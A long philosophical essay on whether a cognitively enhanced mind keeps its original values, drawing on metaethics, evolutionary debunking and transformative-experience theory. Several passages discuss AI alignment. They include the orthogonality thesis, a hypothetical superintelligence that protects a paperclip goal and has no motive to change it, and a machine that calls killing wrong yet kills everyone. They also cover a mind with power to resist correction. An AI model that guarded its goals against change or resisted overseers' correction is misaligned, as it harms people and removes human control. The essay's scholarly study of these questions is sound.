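Michael Smith, whose account of fully rational desire appeared under the fourth criterion, thinks that good people are not fundamentally moved by this kind of motive. His argument, as Lillehammer sets it out, starts from the fact that a good and strong-willed person's motives reliably follow her moral judgments. Suppose a woman who has always voted libertarian loses an argument with a friend, concludes that she ought to vote for the social democrats, and becomes motivated to do so. Externalists hold that moral judgments do not necessarily motivate, so they have to explain her new motive another way. Her old desire to vote libertarian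 can't explain it. A standing desire to do whatever is right could, but Smith objects that this would make her a moral fetishist, like a man who wants to save his wife rather than a stranger only because he believes it is right. Smith concludes that moral judgment itself motivates people, unless they are practically irrational.

Lillehammer replies that the example of the wife involves no change of values, so it does not show how good people are motivated when their values change. A man who always thought morality undemanding might become convinced that he must sacrifice everything he has, perhaps even his life. It seems harsh to call him a fetishist if at first he is moved only by a general wish to do right. Lillehammer also describes a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband and meets someone charming at a party. She is indifferent to her husband's feelings that evening, but she does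 not have an affair because she still wants to do the right thing. A father who reports his murderous son to the police, knowing that the boy will be executed, may also act only because it is right, and we should hardly require him to want his son's death for its own sake.

These are good replies, and other philosophers have also disagreed with Smith. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argues that Smith fails to show that someone unmoved by her moral judgments must be irrational. Bosco (2025) questions whether the charge of fetishism defeats externalism. But the charge has been influential. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that a rival view has recently replaced Kant's view that an act earns moral praise when someone does it because it is right. On the rival view, the person earns praise by responding to the features that make the act right.

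Whether an enhancement preserves a person's values depends on which of these desires they had beforehand, and most people probably have both. Suppose an enhancement permanently removed the woman's affection for her husband but not her wish to do right. She would go on treating him well but would have lost something she valued. Before Mira's enhancement, her colleagues could ask whether she would want to stop caring about her promises if they turned out to have no moral weight. If she would not, then promises matter to her in their own right, and finding the moral truth would not be enough to preserve her values.

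### The case that better minds find moral truth

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers contrasted two views of how a mind's values might change as it became more intelligent. Hume thought a perfectly rational being could value anything at all. Kant thought some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers imagined an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of minds creates a more intelligent one. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent minds are also more rational, minds would become more moral as they became more intelligent. They might also reject their predecessors' values as irrational, which would make those values harder to preserve. Chalmers was more sympathetic to Hume but not certain. He noted that Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality, in which case a mind could become more intelligent without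 becoming more rational in Kant's sense.

History offers some evidence for the optimistic view. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) points to a long movement towards liberal values, by which he means recognizing people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Slavery was once common and is now illegal in every country. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, partly, Huemer thinks, because attitudes to killing changed. He argues that if moral beliefs came only from emotions, genes and culture, we could not explain why so many societies have moved in the same direction. He thinks this happened because liberalism is correct and people are gradually discovering that it is.

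Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the same history fits antirealism better. The dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) suggests that growing wealth may have made societies liberal. It quotes Huemer's reply that evolution had no time to produce a gene for liberalism in rich societies, because nearly all our ancestors were poor. But wealth could have this effect without such a gene, for instance if people are less harsh when they feel secure.

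Even if Huemer is right, his evidence concerns whole societies. Europeans in 1300 had much the same brains as Europeans today, so the improvement he describes came from centuries of argument and experience, not from greater mental capacity. An enhanced mind might go through that process faster, but it might also miss something the process needs, such as objections from people who suffer under the current rules.

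Petersen's argument applies more directly to individual minds, though he wrote it about superintelligent AI. He starts with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even this goal is vague, since it doesn't settle whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts. Nobody could program in the answer to every such question, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. Learning a final goal seems impossible, because if a mind judges its final goal by a further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well all the mind's goals and beliefs fit together, and that coherence can guide a mind without being another of its goals.

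Petersen then argues that coherence extends beyond the individual. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays but minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, knowing that her Tuesday self will try to cancel. Petersen concludes that a coherent planner has to cooperate with her future selves. Software can be copied and altered, so an intelligent machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor. It would also see itself as its designers' successor and learn its goal partly from theirs. The designers' goals are in turn connected to other people's, and Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly the process of making everyone's goals cohere.

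Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from understanding a predecessor's goals to sharing them. A daughter may know exactly why her father wanted her to take over his shop and still not want to run it. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, and he admits that his argument does not cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify completely. The argument suits Mira better, because her values are vague and already involve other people. But coherence alone doesn't settle whether she should make those values fit together by keeping her promises or by breaking the harmful ones.

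### The case that intelligence and goodness can come apart

Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and final goals can vary independently is compatible with moral realism. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, Bostrom argues, a mind could be superb at prediction and planning but lack some other faculty it needs to understand those facts.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any final goal. He observes that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humane Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments with biological weapons on prisoners. Armstrong also argues that anyone who denied the thesis would have to believe that, for some goal, a human society that badly wanted to design an efficient agent with that goal would fail, even with a million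 years and huge resources. He finds this very hard to believe.

Armstrong sets moral realism aside, and his thesis, like Bostrom's, is only about which agents are possible. Rich misers can exist even if most people become more generous as they grow richer. Similarly, intelligent agents with terrible goals could exist even if enhancement morally improved most human minds. His argument gives Mira's colleagues a reason not to infer good values from her intelligence, but they can't use it to predict what her enhancement will do.

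Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), adds that knowing what is right is different from caring about it. Peter Railton has suggested that minds learn to respond to moral and non-moral features of the world together, so a generally intelligent system would tend to develop moral abilities. Dung replies that a superintelligent machine might write the best ethics papers ever written and still care only about making paperclips. It might also be able to reconsider that goal but, like other agents that protect their goals, have no motive to change it.

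One might hope to close this gap with an argument that Dung attributes to Olle Häggström, which combines three claims: there are moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent mind would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act right is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the first claim. On the third, whether moral judgment necessarily motivates, 41 per cent said yes and 45 per cent no.

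But Dung argues that the claim about motivation only restricts what we may call a moral judgment. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, defenders of the claim could say that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not have prevented the killings. Similarly, if the enhanced Mira explained the ethics of promising perfectly and felt no pull to act on it, they could deny that she was making moral judgments, but this would not protect anyone who relied on her word.

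Dung allows that final goals might be independent of intelligence in AI but not in humans, who seem to revise their goals through reflection. An emulated human might therefore be more likely than a paperclip machine to act on what she discovers. This gives some hope for Mira, provided enhancement does not damage her capacity to care.

### Whether our values track moral facts

A mind that wants to do right may still have no reliable way to find out what is right. Dale and Saad (2024) explain this worry in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once took a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief might still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

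Street argued in 2006 that natural selection had a similar effect on values. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not they had a real duty to do so. We have no reason to think that knowing moral facts would have helped people reproduce. If such facts are independent of us, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence.

This argument threatens the enhanced mind too, because Mira's improved reasoning starts from moral beliefs that she inherited from the original. If those beliefs have no connection with the moral facts, she could make them perfectly consistent without getting closer to the truth. Huemer answers that people know some moral truths through reason, much as they know mathematics. He accepts that genes and culture explain a great deal of what people believe about morality, and that perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs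 amount to knowledge. If he is right, improving Mira's reasoning might help her find more of those truths. Street's own response was to give up independent moral facts in favour of constructivism, on which moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's moral attitudes. This avoids the worry that evolution has misled us about the moral facts, because they would depend on our attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do.

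Some debunking arguments challenge only particular values. Dale and Saad mention François Jaquet, who argues that people favour their own species because of tribal tendencies and that this preference is therefore unjustified. His argument supports Mira's donations if she used to discount insects because of such tendencies.

But Dale and Saad warn that an AI trained to accept this argument might go on to discard its concern for friends and family, which may also have tribal origins. Mira could make the same mistake with her promises. Respect for promises may have evolved because it helps people cooperate, but sympathy for the suffering probably evolved too. If she dismisses her old respect for promises because it evolved, without asking where her sympathy came from, her colleagues should suspect that she is making excuses.

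### What a realist can still fear

Even a confident moral realist has reason to worry about enhancement, because the enhanced mind must both find the moral facts and care about them. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that there are moral facts. If there are, she thinks the enhanced mind has a 60 per cent chance of finding them and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance of acting on them. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how someone could be confident that moral facts exist and still think the enhanced mind probably won't find and act on them.

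The moral truth might also be unwelcome. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared telling a superintelligent AI to do what is morally right with telling it to follow humanity's extrapolated volition. The first instruction avoids having to decide whose wishes to extrapolate and how, and it would rule out an atrocity that idealized humans wanted. But it could be extremely demanding. If the right thing to do is to maximize pleasure, the AI might convert everything, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

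Bostrom considered a compromise in which the AI would do what our extrapolated volition prefers among morally permissible actions. He also suggested that if there were no suitable moral facts, the AI could fall back on extrapolated volition or shut itself down. Petersen points out that extrapolated volition resembles some theories of what makes acts right, such as the theory that right acts are those an ideal observer would approve of. If a theory of that kind is true, telling the AI to do what is right might lead to much the same results as telling it to follow our extrapolated volition.

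The original person could also lose something even if enhancement made her morally better. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, argues that some interests can be fully satisfied only if the people who have them still exist. Someone who wants to live in a more cooperative society gets only part of what she wants if a radically altered successor lives there in her place. A realist can therefore welcome the enhanced Mira's discoveries and still regret losing the Mira who loved her promises.

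### Realism and its rivals

An idealizing subjectivist holds that what matters for a person depends on what an improved version of that person would want, while a simple subjectivist holds that it depends on what the person actually values. An error theorist holds that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that no such facts exist. The table pairs each view with the answer that fits it most naturally.

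| View | What makes moral claims true | What to preserve | Verdict on Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants | The aim of valuing what is really good, and the ability to find out what that is | She kept her values if she had this aim and is now closer to the truth |
| Constructivism | The result of a specified procedure applied to people's moral attitudes | The attitudes she reasons from, and a sound procedure | Each change passes if the procedure leads to it from her old attitudes |
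| Idealizing subjectivism | What a person would want if she knew more and reasoned better | Whatever the idealized original would value | Her donations probably pass; her promises depend on the original's settled wishes |
| Simple subjectivism | What a person actually values | The original's actual values | Her donations pass if only her beliefs about insects changed; her broken promises fail if she valued promises for their own sake |
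| Error theory | Nothing, because there are no moral facts | Nothing for moral reasons, though she may want to keep what she cares about | She discovered no moral truth, but we can still compare what she cares about before and after |

These pairings are not strict. A realist may want to keep her love for her friends even if morality does not require it, and an error theorist may want to protect her own concern for the poor. Simple subjectivism also gives no reason to prefer the original Mira's values to the enhanced Mira's, since each has her own. The original can object to the change and the enhanced Mira can approve of it without either being mistaken about what matters to her.

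### What to ask for when unsure

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right could act on the one she finds most credible. Dale and Saad object that this ignores how much is at stake if she is wrong. She could instead weigh each view by its probability, as she would weigh uncertain facts. That is more sensible, but it requires comparing gains and losses across moral theories, and there is no agreed way to do this.

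A rough comparison can still help. Suppose the enhanced Mira wants to erase her remaining unease about broken promises, and her colleagues think it 70 per cent likely that her new view is an improvement. If they are right, erasing the unease permanently is worth 100 units, and a reversible change is worth 90 because it leaves her with some doubts. If she has been corrupted, the permanent change loses 200 units and the reversible one only 20, because her colleagues can undo it. The permanent change is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 units on average, and the reversible one 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 20 = 57. With these made-up figures, her colleagues should prefer the reversible change unless they are at least about 95 per cent sure that her new view is an improvement. Giving some probability to error theory would not alter their choice, because if it is true, neither change brings any moral gain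 or loss.

Dale and Saad recommend similar caution for powerful AI. They think it is better for such a system to change its values too little than too much in response to debunking arguments, provided its overseers can correct it later. A bad change could make a safe system dangerous, while a good change would not by itself make a dangerous system safe. This reasoning applies to Mira if she has enough power to resist correction. It is weaker when delay does serious harm. If insects suffer as she believes, keeping her old values for another decade could be a terrible mistake.

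Dale and Saad also propose giving power to a group of AI systems with different moral outlooks and letting the group act only when most or all of them agree. Mira's colleagues could try this with several enhanced copies of her, starting some with more confidence in moral realism and others with less. Agreement among copies that shared a fault would prove little, so at least some members of the group should be other people.

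In the meantime, they could let her move her donations, since that change is compatible with most of the views in the table and easy to reverse. They could hold her to the promises that people already rely on, except in emergencies that the original would have recognized. Before making new promises, she could tell people that she will break her word if keeping it would do harm, so that they can decide whether to rely on her.

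## Whether the original can judge a self it cannot yet understand

People who deal with the enhanced Mira can ask her what she will do before they rely on her promises. The original Mira was in a worse position when her colleagues described the enhanced mind to her. She had never reasoned at that level, so she may not have understood what she was rejecting. If an original can't understand the mind described to it, its approval or horror isn't good evidence about whether its values will survive.

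The best-known argument that people cannot yet understand the self they would become comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014). She wrote mainly about ordinary turning points such as parenthood, and other philosophers have since applied her argument to enhancement.

### Why imagining the outcome fails

Standard decision theory needs a value for every outcome. When the outcome is a life the chooser would lead, she usually finds its value by imagining what it would be like. Paul argues that this method fails for some of the most important choices people make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, her argument depends on two kinds of change happening together.

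An experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches her what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, repeats Paul's example of durian, a fruit that people say smells like dead rats and that they either love or despise when they eat it. Someone who has only heard this doesn't know how durian tastes or whether she will like it. An experience transforms someone personally if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Paul calls an experience transformative only if it does both.

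Someone facing only an unfamiliar experience, or only a change in what they want, still has something to go on. A woman who has never tasted durian can expect to judge it by much the same tastes she has now, and little is lost if she dislikes it. A man who has moved back and forth between ambitious work and a quiet life may want different things in each, but he remembers both and can compare them. On Paul's view, a woman deciding whether to have her first child has neither advantage. She can't picture life as a parent, so she can't assign it a value, and she can't rely on her present tastes because parenthood may replace them. Even if she learned how she would feel as a parent, she would still have to decide whether to go by what she wants now or what she would want then.

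Paul's conclusion applies only to people who want to choose by comparing how the lives they might lead would feel from the inside. She does not deny that people can have good reasons to become parents. *Choosing to be changed*, a 2017 article on her argument, gives Elizabeth Barnes's example of a queen who has a child because the throne needs an heir, a reason that does not depend on what motherhood is like.

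### Choosing for or against discovery

Paul's own solution changes what the person is choosing between. A woman who doesn't know what parenthood would be like can still know whether she wants to find out. If she values discovering who she would become, she can rationally have a child for that reason. Paul thinks that if she refuses, she must prefer not to discover this, and she can't justify refusing by saying her present life would feel better.

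Paul's proposal to choose a life for what it would reveal has gaps. People who have a child should want more from parenthood than a discovery, because the child deserves that. The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative lives, such as becoming a nun and becoming a mother, since both would reveal something new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that Paul gives no way to value one discovery more than another.

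The gaps matter more when the aim is to preserve values. If the original Mira agreed to enhancement to find out who she would become, she would get what she wanted whether she became wiser or more corrupt. Her choice might be rational, but it would not be evidence that she had kept her values.

*Choosing to be changed* proposes relying more on what a person already stands for. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering work in a Syrian war hospital. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and these commitments give her a reason to go, however it feels. Similarly, the original Mira could refuse an enhancement because it would make her break promises that people rely on. She would not need to imagine being the enhanced mind to have that reason.

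Julia's commitments justify her decision when she makes it, but they don't guarantee that she will still have them when she comes home. War might leave her indifferent to strangers. So this proposal is a better way to choose than Paul's, and it identifies what the original wants to protect. But we need other evidence to know whether the enhancement would protect it.

### Whether enhancement is this kind of experience

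Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) apply Paul's argument to enhancement in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*. They start from the premise that a choice is rational, in the sense of pursuing what the chooser values, only if she considers enough substantial information. They add that, by definition, nobody can get that information about a transformative experience before choosing it, and that some enhancements are or cause such experiences. They conclude that in some cases it may be impossible in principle to choose enhancement rationally.

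They explain the first premise with a game show. A contestant wants as much money as possible and must pick one of two boxes, a fluffy orange one that makes a vague noise and a shiny purple one that makes a loud noise. These facts don't help her choose. If she learns that the purple box always holds the larger prize, she has enough information and should take that box.

The example also suggests a weakness in the argument. The contestant never learns what is in the purple box, only that it reliably contains more of what she wants. Likewise, an original with reliable evidence about an enhancement's results might choose well without being able to imagine them. Lyreskog and McKeown could answer that the contestant already knows what money is worth to her, while the value of being enhanced may depend on what being enhanced is like. That answer works for someone who seeks a better experience,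 but less well for someone who wants to relieve more suffering, because she can measure how much she relieves.

The second premise is true by definition, so the argument depends largely on whether any real enhancement would be transformative in this strong sense. Lyreskog and McKeown have in mind very large changes, such as an IQ of 500 or several minds joined into one. They compare the first people to undergo them with the first astronauts. Before the 1960s nobody could describe seeing the whole Earth from space, and many astronauts have since said the sight changed their sense of what matters. Earlier astronauts' reports have not made the experience less transformative for later ones.

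Lyreskog and McKeown do not claim that most enhancements are like this, and they don't propose a ban, since we let people have children. They also accept that someone who mainly wants to explore new states of mind could rationally choose enhancement. But unlike Paul, they suggest that refusing is easier to justify than accepting, because the original knows her present life and how she values it. They admit that a critic might demand knowledge of both options. The critic has a point, because knowing that her present life is good doesn't tell her whether it is better than the alternative. Her life will also change if she refuses, since she will still age and change her mind.

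*Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (Tubig and Klein, 2024) describes interviews that provide some evidence about whether people can imagine being enhanced. The researchers spoke to people who seemed to be at risk of dementia, judging by family history or genetic tests. Each had a close relative with the condition, so they had seen how much a change in thinking can alter a life. The researchers showed them short videos about imaginary brain implants. One implant improved short-term memory, so its user could remember a long grocery list without writing it down.

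Most people could discuss the ethics of such implants in general, but some struggled to say how they would experience them. They asked for technical details, or compared the implants to pacemakers, hearing aids and science fiction. One person was delighted at the idea of getting back the mind they had at 20. They found the idea of going beyond that interesting, but said, "I have no idea what that would be like."

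Tubig and Klein suggest that these people were facing a transformative experience, but the evidence is weak. The study was unfinished, the paper does not give the number of interviewees, and some of its quotations come from an earlier study of implants meant as treatment. The researchers also acknowledge that the videos may have told people too little. Another reason for doubt is that the memory implant is mild. A person who already shops with a written list knows what it is like to have every item available, so if she can't picture remembering the list, she may need a better description or more time to think. The interviews show that some people find enhancement hard to imagine, but they don't show that nobody could imagine it.

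### The case for stopping near human limits

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks we understand enough about radical enhancement to refuse it. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) describes Agar's position and then criticizes it. Agar supports moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to within or close to what humans can now achieve. He rejects enhancement that goes far beyond this, such as an intellect dramatically greater than Einstein's. He argues that if people fully understood what radical enhancement involved, they would prefer to stay much as they are.

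Agar's main reason is that members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. He therefore wants humans to judge enhancements by human standards rather than by how much they increase some capacity. A chess lover who enjoys following a plan as it unfolds might get nothing from games between machines that play better but whose plans she can't follow. If she became able to follow them, her old games with friends might bore her. As Lyreskog and McKeown report Agar's view, experiences become less meaningful to us the further they lie beyond the normal human range, because we are less able to engage with them.

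Agar also warns, much as Harman did, that an enhanced person may be glad of a choice that was wrong by her earlier values. The original person therefore has a reason not to count the enhanced person's expected satisfaction as a benefit by her current values.

Blackford doubts that human values are uniform enough for Agar's argument. People everywhere care about their kin and their own society's survival, but beyond these basics their values differ greatly. Many people also resent human limits, so human values may favour exceeding those limits. Blackford finds nothing in reason or morality that requires people to remain human.

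But he agrees with Agar that no set of values has authority over people regardless of what they want. He therefore thinks it plausible that we can only choose by our present values. We can't choose by values we don't yet have, and even a decision to defer to a future self must appeal to something we care about now.

This is less conservative than it sounds because, as Blackford points out, present values are partly open to change. Children generally want to become adults, even if they sense that adults care about different things. Whole societies can be open in the same way. If people in the past had foreseen that their descendants would abandon many sexual taboos and many old reasons for going to war, they might have prevented changes that now seem good.

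Openness makes a change acceptable to the original, but it doesn't mean the original's values are preserved. A girl who loves horses may cheerfully expect to outgrow them, but once she does, she hasn't kept that love. The original may also be open to changing some values but not others. Mira might welcome new views about which charities deserve her money and still refuse to reconsider her promises, so the engineers should ask which values she is willing to revise before they enhance her.

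Blackford still thinks radical enhancement calls for caution, because people can't know what it would be like when it would change their values and nobody has yet been through it. A medical student can watch doctors and read about their lives, but a person considering radical enhancement has no one to watch. He concludes that people should try moderate enhancement first, then take stock and decide again before going further. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave similar advice about big decisions in general, for example that a couple might live together before they marry. Both recommendations turn an irreversible leap into stages that people can partly observe, which reduces their ignorance at each stage, though a series of acceptable stages may still lead somewhere the original would have rejected.

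### Giving both selves a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that decision theory still works when preferences change. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a person can use evidence about how others' preferences changed to predict her own. If 95 per cent of new parents wished they were childless again, she would assume a 95 per cent chance of wishing the same. She then weights and combines the values of her past, present and future selves, and chooses the option with the highest total.

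To see how this works, leave out past selves and suppose the predictions are certain. The present self rates enhancement 2 and staying as she is 6. The enhanced self would rate enhancement 9 and staying 1. Multiplying each rating by its self's weight and adding the results gives these totals:

| Weight of present self | Weight of enhanced self | Enhancement | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 |
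| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0 |

Staying unenhanced scores higher with the first pair of weights, and enhancement scores higher with the second. The result changes when the present self's weight falls below two thirds, so whoever sets the weights can decide the outcome.

Neither self is neutral about the weights. The original could protect her present values by giving herself a weight of 0.7, and the enhanced self would want her to have less. If each self's weight depended on how long it would exist, an original who expected to live for centuries after enhancement would have almost no say. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian who holds socialist ideals but will inherit a fortune. He tells his wife that if he loses those ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. He might go to the other extreme and give his rich future self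 no weight. Mira's colleagues could agree on weights before anyone learned the ratings, so that nobody could choose weights to get the result they wanted. But they would still need a reason for those weights, and enhancement might change how much a person cares about her future selves.

The calculation also assumes that a 9 from one self means as much as a 9 from the other, although the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Suppose one unit on the enhanced self's scale is worth half a unit on the original's. Its ratings then become 4.5 for enhancement and 0.5 for staying. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, enhancement scores 3.0 and staying 3.8, which reverses the result. Crockett likens this to comparing how much different people value things, since in both cases the minds are inaccessible to each other. Pettigrew tries to put the functions on a common scale, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia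 of Philosophy, whether any such comparison works remains an open question. The unit would be easiest to fix if both selves cared equally about some ordinary thing, such as avoiding a toothache, but they might not after a radical enhancement.

The table also counts the enhanced self's rating of staying, although that self will never exist if the original stays. The philosopher R. A. Briggs has proposed counting only the preferences that a person actually has at some time in her life. Suppose that if the original stays, her later unenhanced self will still rate staying 6. Staying then scores 6 whatever the weights, which beats both of enhancement's scores, 4.1 and 4.8. Enhancement would win only if the present self had less than about 43 per cent of the weight. Briggs's proposal seems fairer to the original, since a merely possible mind has no complaint if nobody creates it.

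Even so, engineers could raise the total for enhancement by building a mind that is easy to please. If the enhanced self rated its own existence 20, enhancement would score 7.4 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and would win under either way of counting. A person who wanted to keep her values should not treat that higher score as a reason to change. Pettigrew's method is meant to find a rational choice, and a change can be rational by his standard while destroying what the original cared about. For example, the original rates enhancement only 2 even when it wins by 4.8 to 4.0.

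Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people. The objection is serious for someone deciding how to live her own life, but it matters less here. A pupil can keep a dead teacher's values, so comparing two minds as if they were two people may be a good way to see whether the later one has kept the earlier one's values.

### Aspiring to values one only half understands

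Callard offers a different account in *Aspiration* (2018), which begins with people who try to acquire a value. A woman who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what experts taste, but she drinks attentively because she suspects there is something worth appreciating. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning provisional and aimed at a good the person only dimly grasps. As her palate improves, she comes to understand what she was looking for.

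On Callard's account, a person can rationally choose a transformation without being able to imagine the result. She also thinks that many such changes are less sudden than they look. A couple who decide to have a child may have spent years thinking about it and learning what parents do, so the decision is one moment in a longer change.

Aspiration suggests how an original could already have a stake in a value she doesn't fully understand. Suppose that, before her enhancement, Mira suspected that her concern for the poor was too narrow. She read about animal minds, visited farms and asked biologists to correct her, but never quite saw why an insect's suffering should matter. If the enhanced Mira understands, she has completed something the original began. If the original had never thought about animals, the same concern for insects would need some other connection to her old values.

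Blackford doubts that radical enhancement can yet be an aspiration of this kind. Callard contrasts aspiration with the trip of a young American who travels around Europe to "find herself", with no particular change in mind. Because there is no one to imitate or learn from, Blackford says, choosing radical enhancement is more like that trip, and riskier.

This is probably right about the enhanced mind as a whole, but a person might still aspire to one part of it. Mira could know that she wants to be better at noticing who a promise will hurt, even if she can't imagine the rest of her future mind, because she has already improved at this by ordinary means and knows what improvement looks like. But a corrupted Mira could also describe her loss as an aspiration, claiming that she had always wanted to be free of her scruples. Her colleagues would need evidence from before the enhancement, such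 as what she practised and whose criticism she sought. Evidence that she aspired to become more sensitive to harm would support some changes in how she keeps promises, but not a general indifference to promises.

### Judging without imagining

Some of Paul's critics deny that people are as ignorant as she claims. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling, or watched a friend become a parent, has some evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that if helping to raise a sibling taught someone enough, becoming a parent would not be transformative for her. This reply protects Paul's definition but makes her argument less general, since any relevant experience might exempt a person from it. Tubig and Klein make a similar point to Harman's, using the example of a childless friend who lives with new parents and helps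 with the baby. It seems wrong to say that this friend understands parenthood no better than a stranger.

Other critics say people can choose well even if they can't imagine the result. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa describe a mystery box that gives a good experience to everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe it afterwards. People who trust reports that the experience is good have good reason to look. Paul answers that people who look for this reason rely on the value others put on the experience, whereas an authentic choice about their own lives should rest on the value they give it themselves.

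Authenticity is less important when we want to know whether an enhanced mind will care about the same things as the original. Testimony could help to answer that question, but nobody has been radically enhanced. The closest witnesses are people with one extraordinary ability. Tubig and Klein mention AJ, a woman who remembered her past in extreme detail and described it as a film that never stopped. Her experience shows that a better memory can be a burden, but we can learn little from her case about a mind that also reasons better.

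Testimony from other people can also mislead because the listener may be unusual. Sarah Moss, another philosopher, gives the example of childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do. A woman who plans to decline pain relief, or hasn't decided, can't assume that her chance is one in two. Emulation could remove much of this difficulty. Engineers could enhance one copy of Mira and let it report to an unenhanced copy. The witness would share the listener's memories and values up to the moment of copying, so the listener could ask about each promise she remembers making. She still should not accept the witness's word that all is well, because enhancement might have corrupted the witness, but she could learn what it now does and what arguments it gives, and compare these with what she cares about.

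Much of what the original Mira needs is structural knowledge of how the enhanced mind works and chooses, rather than knowledge of how its life feels. This includes which promises it would break, what it would give up to keep one, and what evidence would change its mind. Nathaniel Sharadin makes a related reply about parenthood. People know that it usually brings less sleep and less money, and many know what those are like. A voter can also judge whether a candidate shares her views on taxes without knowing what it is like to be the candidate. Similarly, Mira can see that a mind does not value promises as she does if it breaks them whenever that does slightly more good than harm.

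Structural knowledge is also limited, since an accurate description of what the enhanced mind does may leave out its reasons, perhaps because the original could not follow them. Suppose the enhanced mind breaks a promise after working out how doing so would affect ten thousand people. The original can learn that it broke the promise, and perhaps that fewer people suffered, but she cannot check the reasoning. If she rejects the mind for this, she may be rejecting a conclusion that her own values support.

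### What the original can still judge

Paul's argument is strongest against the test of advance approval, because that test relies on the judgment of a mind that lacks the experience. Its strength varies from one value to another. The original Mira knew what it was like to keep promises, to want to break them and to rely on someone else's word, so her horror at a mind that breaks promises casually deserves weight. It deserves less if the enhanced mind breaks them because it can sympathize with thousands of people at once, since she has never felt anything like that.

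A test that requires both minds to approve still relies on the original mind, which may be unable to judge a self it cannot yet understand. Asking only the enhanced mind avoids this problem because that mind has had the experience, but the experience may also be why it approves. The enhanced mind may also be unable to compare its two lives. Crockett raises the possibility that transformation can take away a person's knowledge of what her earlier experiences were like. For example, a mind that now remembers everything might no longer know what it was like to forgive a friend partly because its memory of the quarrel had faded.

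Observers can still compare dispositions before and after enhancement, because they don't have to imagine either mind from the inside. They will find some outcomes toward which the original had no attitude, because she had no idea what they would be like. The woman who could not rank life as a nun against life as a painter had a gap of this kind. The original loses none of her values if the enhanced mind fills such gaps.

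The original can also judge many ways of changing without understanding the self they would produce. She can accept being changed by evidence and argument, and refuse drugs that would dull her conscience. Her ignorance matters more when a change is legitimate only because she consented to its result, since she may not know what she agreed to.

Idealized extrapolation does not escape the problem unless someone creates the idealized judge, with whatever experience the original lacked. Otherwise, ordinary people have to predict the judge's verdict, and they know no more than the original about what enhancement is like. The argument does not change what is morally true, since whether insect suffering matters does not depend on what Mira can imagine. She can also still say whether she would want to keep caring about her promises if they turned out to have no moral weight.

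Advance directives raise a version of this problem in medicine. Some people sign them to give instructions for their care in case dementia leaves them unable to decide. Lyreskog and McKeown report Emily Walsh's argument that such directives should have little or no force, because dementia transforms people into selves they could not have understood when they signed. If she is right, Mira's written instructions might not entitle her colleagues to control how the enhanced Mira lives. But they would still be some of the best evidence of what the original Mira cared about, because she did not need to understand her future self to write down that her word mattered to her.

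## What happens to a value when its concepts are replaced

Before her enhancement, Mira can write down that she cares about keeping her promises or protecting a certain friend, but she has to use her own concepts, such as "promise", "friend" and "person". A much more capable mind may describe the world in other terms, and some of her concepts may have no clear counterpart among them. The enhanced Mira could then remember exactly what the original Mira cared about and still not know what caring about it now requires.

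A mind's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values refer to things that its new picture of the world does not contain.

### A believer who loses her faith

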